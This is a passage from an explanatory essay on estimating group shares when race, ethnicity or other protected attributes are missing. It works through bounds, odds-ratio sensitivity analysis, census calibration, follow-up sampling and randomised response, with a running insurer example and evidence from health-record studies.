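To find out who leaves the attribute blank, researchers need a second source that records it for the same people. Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information*, linked the health records of 5.86 million US primary care patients to their answers in the census or a large Census Bureau survey. Race and ethnicity were missing from 19.3% of the health records, and the patients with missing data had a different racial and ethnic mix from the rest. Shares calculated only from the records that include race and ethnicity would therefore be biased.

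Another 8.0% of patients had a different race or ethnicity in the two sources. Together, the gaps and mismatches affected the estimated group differences in all 50 health outcomes that Ouyang and colleagues examined. For example, the rate of type 2 diabetes diagnoses among Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients changed by 24%. The census is also an imperfect benchmark, as Ouyang and colleagues cite earlier work in which about 6% of people gave a different race or ethnicity in the 2010 census than in 2000.

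A large difference in missingness between groups does not prove that the data are MNAR, because the groups may use clinics that differ in how routinely they ask. Dean and Ruddle (2026), in *Using classification and regression trees (CART) to investigate unknown ethnicity records*, analysed 24.2 million emergency attendances in England. Ethnicity was unknown for 14.9% of them overall, but for 11% at accident and emergency departments and 38% at minor injury units and walk-in centres. It was unknown for 18% of attendances by patients aged 21 to 30 and 10% by those aged 91 to 100.

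Dean and Ruddle then fitted decision trees to 20 characteristics of the patients and their visits, and the treatment site was the most important predictor of missing ethnicity. Many of the gaps therefore seem to come from how sites collect data, and an analyst can include the site among the covariates. But the trees could not use the true ethnicity of patients who had none on file, so they cannot show whether patients of different ethnicities at the same site disclose at different rates.

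Missing records sometimes have little effect on the estimated shares of the largest groups. Razieh, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the quality of ethnicity data recorded in health-related administrative data sources*, linked English health records to the 2021 census. Based on each person's most recent entry, 22% of hospital patients had no usable ethnicity. Among the remaining patients, all White categories together made up about 84%, compared with 82% in the census. The relative error is larger for smaller groups. For example, Black African people made up 1.8% of patients with a known ethnicity but 2.3% of people in the census.

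Some of that shortfall may come from misrecording, because hospitals put people in the category "any other ethnic group" about twice as often as the census does. *Consistency, completeness and external validity of ethnicity recording* compared the GP records of 25 million patients, about a fifth of whom had no ethnicity in their GP record, with the census. The shares of the five broad ethnic groups were all within 2.9 percentage points of the census figures. An error of that size is small relative to the White share but would be large for a group that makes up 4% of the population.

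COVID-19 case reports had more gaps. In *Multiple Imputation of Missing Race and Ethnicity*, Zhang, Rose and colleagues (2022) found that 35.8% of the US reports they analysed lacked race and 47.2% lacked ethnicity. In Fulton County, Georgia, which includes most of Atlanta, 36% of the infections reported by August 2020 had no race or ethnicity on file, but the records of all 456 people who died were complete. If the disease was more severe in some groups, those groups would be overrepresented among the complete records.

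*Missing Race and Ethnicity Data among COVID-19 Cases in Massachusetts* refers to mounting evidence that such data are "not missing at random". As in the insurance simulation, that label may be too strong. If the gaps depend only on how ill each person was, and the file records this, the data are missing at random (MAR).

Nearly all of this evidence comes from health care. Insurance customers and loan applicants may have stronger reasons than patients to withhold their ethnicity, because they may fear that it will affect the price or the decision.

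### Worst-case bounds

The insurer knows that 870 of its 10,000 customers belong to group A and that 1,530 do not. It has no record of group membership for the other 7,600. If none of them belongs to group A, the share is 870/10,000, or 8.7%. If all of them do, it is (870 + 7,600)/10,000, or 84.7%. The true share lies between these bounds if the known entries are correct.

The distance between the bounds, 76 points, is the percentage of blanks. Only more disclosure can narrow it. A better attribute model would not help, nor would a larger portfolio with the same disclosure rates. For English acute hospital trusts, where 12.6% of emergency attendances had no known ethnicity, the bounds on any ethnic group's share of attendances are 12.6 points apart. That is narrow enough for some purposes, but too wide to be useful for a group with a 2% share.

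The range narrows considerably if the insurer is confident that members of group A are no more willing to disclose than other customers in the same channel. Within each channel, the proportion of members is then at least as high among the blanks as among the complete records, so group A's share is at least 45% (the averaged-prediction estimate) and at most 84.7%.

### Varying the odds

Nobody seriously expects all the blanks to belong to one group. A sensitivity analysis replaces this extreme with a range of more moderate departures from MAR. Let $\gamma$ be the ratio between the odds of membership among non-disclosers and among disclosers with the same covariates:

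$$\frac{P(A = 1 \mid x, R = 0)}{P(A = 0 \mid x, R = 0)} = \gamma \times \frac{P(A = 1 \mid x, R = 1)}{P(A = 0 \mid x, R = 1)}.$$

MAR corresponds to $\gamma = 1$. Suppose instead that $\gamma = 2$. Among brokers' customers who disclosed, 80% belong to group A, which is odds of 4. Doubling the odds to 8 gives a probability of 8/9, or 88.9%, for those who did not disclose. Online, the odds rise from 0.43 to 0.86 and the probability from 30% to 46.2%. The expected number of members is

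$$870 + 2{,}700 \times 0.889 + 4{,}900 \times 0.462 \approx 5{,}532,$$

so the share is about 55%. This is the second portfolio in the table above. If $\gamma = 0.5$, the probabilities for the blanks are 66.7% and 17.6%, the expected number is 870 + 1,800 + 865 = 3,535, and the share is about 35%.

| Odds among non-disclosers relative to disclosers | Share of group A |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 27% |
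| Half | 35% |
| Equal (MAR) | 45% |
| Double | 55% |
| Four times | 65% |

The sampling error of the original estimate was about one percentage point, far smaller than the uncertainty about who withholds the attribute. The insurer can also work backwards to find the value of $\gamma$ at which a conclusion changes. For group A's share of its customers, the estimate changes from a minority to a majority at $\gamma = 1.4$.

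By Bayes' rule, $\gamma$ is also the ratio of the two groups' odds of withholding the attribute. With $\gamma = 2$, ten of group A's broker customers withhold it for each one who discloses it, compared with five for each one among other broker customers. This makes it easier to choose a range for $\gamma$, because analysts can often find evidence about refusal rates.

One way to choose the range for $\gamma$ is to compare it with the effects of recorded covariates. In the London health records that Pham and colleagues analysed, a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes multiplied the odds of having a recorded ethnicity by 1.39, after adjustment for age, sex and deprivation. For the insurer, buying online multiplies the odds of disclosure by 3.9. If group membership might affect disclosure as strongly as the channel does, the insurer has to consider values of $\gamma$ from 1/3.9 to 3.9, and the share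 could be anywhere from 27% to 65%. This is only a rough guide, since an unmeasured effect can be larger than a measured one. It would be much better to measure $\gamma$ in a similar portfolio, using linked records or a follow-up survey.

The recorded reason for each blank also helps. NHS emergency departments are supposed to enter "not stated" if the patient declined to answer and "not known" if nobody asked or the patient could not answer. If staff at a site decide whom to ask without regard to ethnicity, the patients they did not ask should have a similar ethnic mix to all those they did ask, including those who declined. The refusal rate among people who were asked then matters more than the total percentage of blanks. Based on Dean and Ruddle's counts, that rate is about 8% in acute trusts and 19% in independent organisations, if staff use the codes correctly.

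Suppose a fifth of the customers the insurer asked refused to answer, and the insurer never asked the other customers with blanks. If $\gamma$ for the refusers ranges from 0.5 to 2, the resulting share is now between 42.5% and 47.8%, instead of between 35% and 55%. An insurer that records both cases as blanks loses the information needed to narrow the range.

### Calibrating the blanks to a census

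An organisation that knows the group's total share from elsewhere can solve for $\gamma$ instead of guessing it. Suppose a reliable outside source puts group A at 50% of the insurer's customers. The complete records contribute 8.7 points, so the blanks, which are 76% of the portfolio, must account for the other 41.3. Group A's share among the blanks is then 41.3/76, or 54.3%. Multiplying the odds by 1.4 in both channels raises the share from the 47.8% expected under MAR to 54.3%, and the predicted probabilities for the blanks become 84.8% for brokers and 37.5% online.

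Pham and colleagues built this idea into multiple imputation, which means filling in the missing values several times with random draws from a model, analysing each completed data set, and combining the results. They fit the model to the complete records, then add a constant $\delta$ to its intercept when drawing the missing values. They choose $\delta$, which is the logarithm of $\gamma$ in the notation here, so that the completed data match the census.

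Pham and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 simulated data sets of 5,000 people for each of four patterns of missingness. The goal was to estimate the relationship between a yes-or-no covariate and an outcome when the covariate was missing for about 45% of people. Standard imputation worked when the data were MCAR or MAR. When missingness depended on both the covariate and the outcome, standard imputation was biased, but the calibrated method was not. They did not test a case in which the effect of the covariate on missingness varies with the outcome, and they suspect that a single constant would then not be enough. For the insurer, this would mean a different $\gamma$ in each channel, and one overall total cannot determine both.

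They also applied the method to 404,318 patients of London general practices, 23.4% of whom had no recorded ethnicity. White patients were overrepresented in the recorded data compared with the census. Standard imputation using age, sex, deprivation and diabetes still gave too high a White share, whereas the calibrated method assigned most of the patients with missing ethnicity to the Asian and Black groups. With the usual methods, Asian patients had about 3.6 times the odds of a diabetes diagnosis that White patients had, and Black patients about 2.3 times. Calibration lowered both ratios.

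Pham and colleagues conclude that ethnicity was probably MNAR given these covariates. I find this plausible but not conclusive. The practices in the database might serve parts of London that are whiter than average, in which case the census total was the wrong target. The imputation model also did not include the patient's practice. If practices with many Asian and Black patients recorded ethnicity less often, much of the discrepancy could have arisen without any difference in willingness to disclose, and adding the practice to the model might have removed it. *Ethnic Differences in the Prevalence of Type 2 Diabetes Diagnoses* later adopted the calibrated method on the grounds that completeness may differ between ethnic groups even after such controls.

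Like raking a proxy model, calibration cannot estimate the overall share, because it returns whatever total the analyst supplies. That total must describe the insurer's own customers, and census figures for the surrounding region may not match them. A total from a survey also adds sampling error. In the simulations, using an outside sample of 1,000 people for the total markedly increased the standard errors.

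### Asking a random sample again

The insurer could instead learn about the non-disclosers directly by choosing some of them at random and trying much harder to get an answer, for instance through telephone calls or an independent survey firm.

Suppose the second portfolio is the real one, and the insurer learns the attribute of 400 customers chosen at random from the 7,600 with blanks. About 61.3% of them should belong to group A. The estimated share for the whole portfolio is then

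$$8.7\% + 0.76 \times 61.3\% = 55.3\%,$$

with a standard error of about 1.9 points. This calculation needs neither MAR nor an attribute model, and it removes a ten-point error that another million voluntary records would have left in place.

The follow-up needs answers from nearly everyone in the sample. If 30% of the 400 refuse again, the worst-case bounds are about 23 points apart. That is much narrower than 76, but the insurer must again make an assumption about the people who refused, who may be the most unusual customers. If the follow-up asks the question differently from the original form, the two sets of answers may also not be comparable.

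*Assessing disparities through missing race and ethnicity data* describes how six centres in a US registry of children with arthritis used repeated audits to recover missing data. At these centres, 29% of patients had no recorded race and 31% had no recorded ethnicity. Patients whose data were recovered were more often Hispanic or of "Other" race than patients whose data were complete from the start, so the original complete-record shares were too low for these groups. However, the centres did not draw a random sample, so the patients whose data they recovered may differ from those whose data stayed missing.

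### Randomised response

People who fear the consequences of an answer might give one if nobody could tell what it meant. Warner proposed a method for this in 1965, called randomised response. Each person privately uses a random device, such as a spinner, to select a question. With probability $\pi$ the question is "Do you belong to the group?", and otherwise it is "Are you outside the group?" The interviewer hears only "yes" or "no" and doesn't know which question the person answered.

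If the group's share is $s$, the expected fraction of yeses is

$$\lambda = \pi s + (1 - \pi)(1 - s), \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\lambda - (1 - \pi)}{2\pi - 1}.$$

Suppose each person answers "Do you belong to the group?" with probability 0.75 and "Do you not belong to the group?" otherwise, and 47.5% say yes. The estimated share is (0.475 − 0.25)/0.5, or 45%. A yes raises the probability that a person belongs to the group only from 45% to 71%, and a no lowers it to 21%, so neither answer proves which group the person belongs to.

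This privacy makes the estimate less precise. Dividing by $2\pi - 1 = 0.5$ doubles the sampling error, so the insurer needs about four times as many respondents as with direct questions to get the same precision. The division also magnifies the error from cheating. If a fifth of people, regardless of group, ignore the spinner and always say no, the fraction of yeses falls to 38% and the estimated share to 26%. Randomised response removes one reason for refusing to take part, but people can still refuse, and the answers represent the portfolio only if the people who refuse are similar to those who agree.

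An organisation can also add the noise itself, after collecting the attribute, as in the insurance-pricing work by Zhang and colleagues. With $K$ groups, a record shows one of the wrong groups at random unless it keeps the true one, which happens with probability

$$\pi = \frac{e^\epsilon}{K - 1 + e^\epsilon}.$$

The parameter $\epsilon$ limits how much a record can reveal, because no entry is more than $e^\epsilon$ times as likely for a person in one group as for a person in another. With two groups, $e^\epsilon = 3$ when 75% of records show the person's true group ($\pi = 0.75$). For the same protection with five ethnic groups, only 3/7 of records, or 43%, can show the true group.

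To fit separate claims models for women and men, Zhang and colleagues give each record a weight in both. With $\pi = 0.75$, a record marked "woman" counts 1.5 times in the women's model and −0.5 times in the men's. On average, the negative weights cancel the records that the noise has put in the wrong group. The same weights recover the share of women, since 1.5 × 47.5% − 0.5 × 52.5% = 45%. With $\pi = 0.9$, there is less noise and the weights are only 1.125 and −0.125, so the models are more stable. In their simulations, lowering $\pi$ from 0.9 to 0.8 made the results only slightly worse, but lowering it to 0.7 made them considerably worse.

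Using the wrong value of $\pi$ can badly distort an estimated share. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the portfolio and $\pi$ is 0.75, so 30% of the records indicate membership in the group. An analyst who assumes $\pi$ is 0.80 estimates the share at 16.7%, and one who assumes it is 0.70 estimates it at zero. This fits the asymmetry in Zhang and colleagues' error bound. When they estimated $\pi$ from 1,338 US health insurance records, their estimate was too low at all three noise levels they tried. An organisation that deliberately adds noise should therefore write down the rate it used.

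### Discounts for disclosure

An insurer could pay people to disclose, for example with a small discount. If more people respond, the worst-case bounds will narrow, but the averaged-prediction estimate can get worse. Suppose disclosure was MAR before the discount, and the discount raises the disclosure rate to 60% for members of group A and 40% for everyone else, perhaps because members have lower incomes. The insurer now knows the attribute for 49% of its customers, up from 24%. But among those who disclosed, members make up 85.7% of broker customers and 39.1% of online ones, and averaging these over the portfolio gives a share of 53.1%. The estimate was correct before the discount and is now eight points too high.

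The insurer can learn something about this selection by varying the discount at random. Customers who receive different offers then have the same mix of groups, apart from chance. If a model fitted to customers offered a large discount predicts a clearly different share from one fitted to customers offered none, disclosure cannot be MAR under both offers. Matching results are reassuring but don't prove MAR, because some people may refuse however large the discount. Including income or its proxies among the covariates would also help if money is the reason for the difference.

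### When MAR is a reasonable assumption

The best argument for MAR is that many blanks have little to do with how the person feels about the question. Staff forget to ask, a website skips the field, or a company buys a block of policies without the attribute. An analyst who has the site, channel, date and form on file can account for most of these blanks. Pham and colleagues note that researchers usually respond to doubts about MAR by adding variables to the imputation model, which is easier than modelling refusal.

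But the extra covariates must be recorded for the people whose attribute is missing. Dean and Ruddle found that 62 other variables were missing more often when ethnicity was unknown. The largest increase, 15 percentage points, was for the medical investigations the patient had received. Adding many covariates also reduces overlap, because some combinations will have hardly any complete records. Even detailed records of the sales process don't measure a customer's fear of discrimination. If that fear is more common in one group, customers with identical records will still disclose at different rates across groups.

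Covariates that predict the attribute well reduce the error when MAR fails, because a change in the odds has little effect on probabilities close to 0 or 100%. Suppose names and addresses gave each of the insurer's customers either a 98% or a 2% chance of belonging to group A, with the overall share still 45% and the attribute still missing for 76% of customers, with the blanks spread evenly. Varying $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 2 would then move the estimated share only between about 44% and 46%. An insurer estimating the share of women can get close to this with first names. For an attribute that nothing on file predicts well, such as sexual orientation, the estimate depends almost entirely on what the analyst assumes about the people who did not answer.
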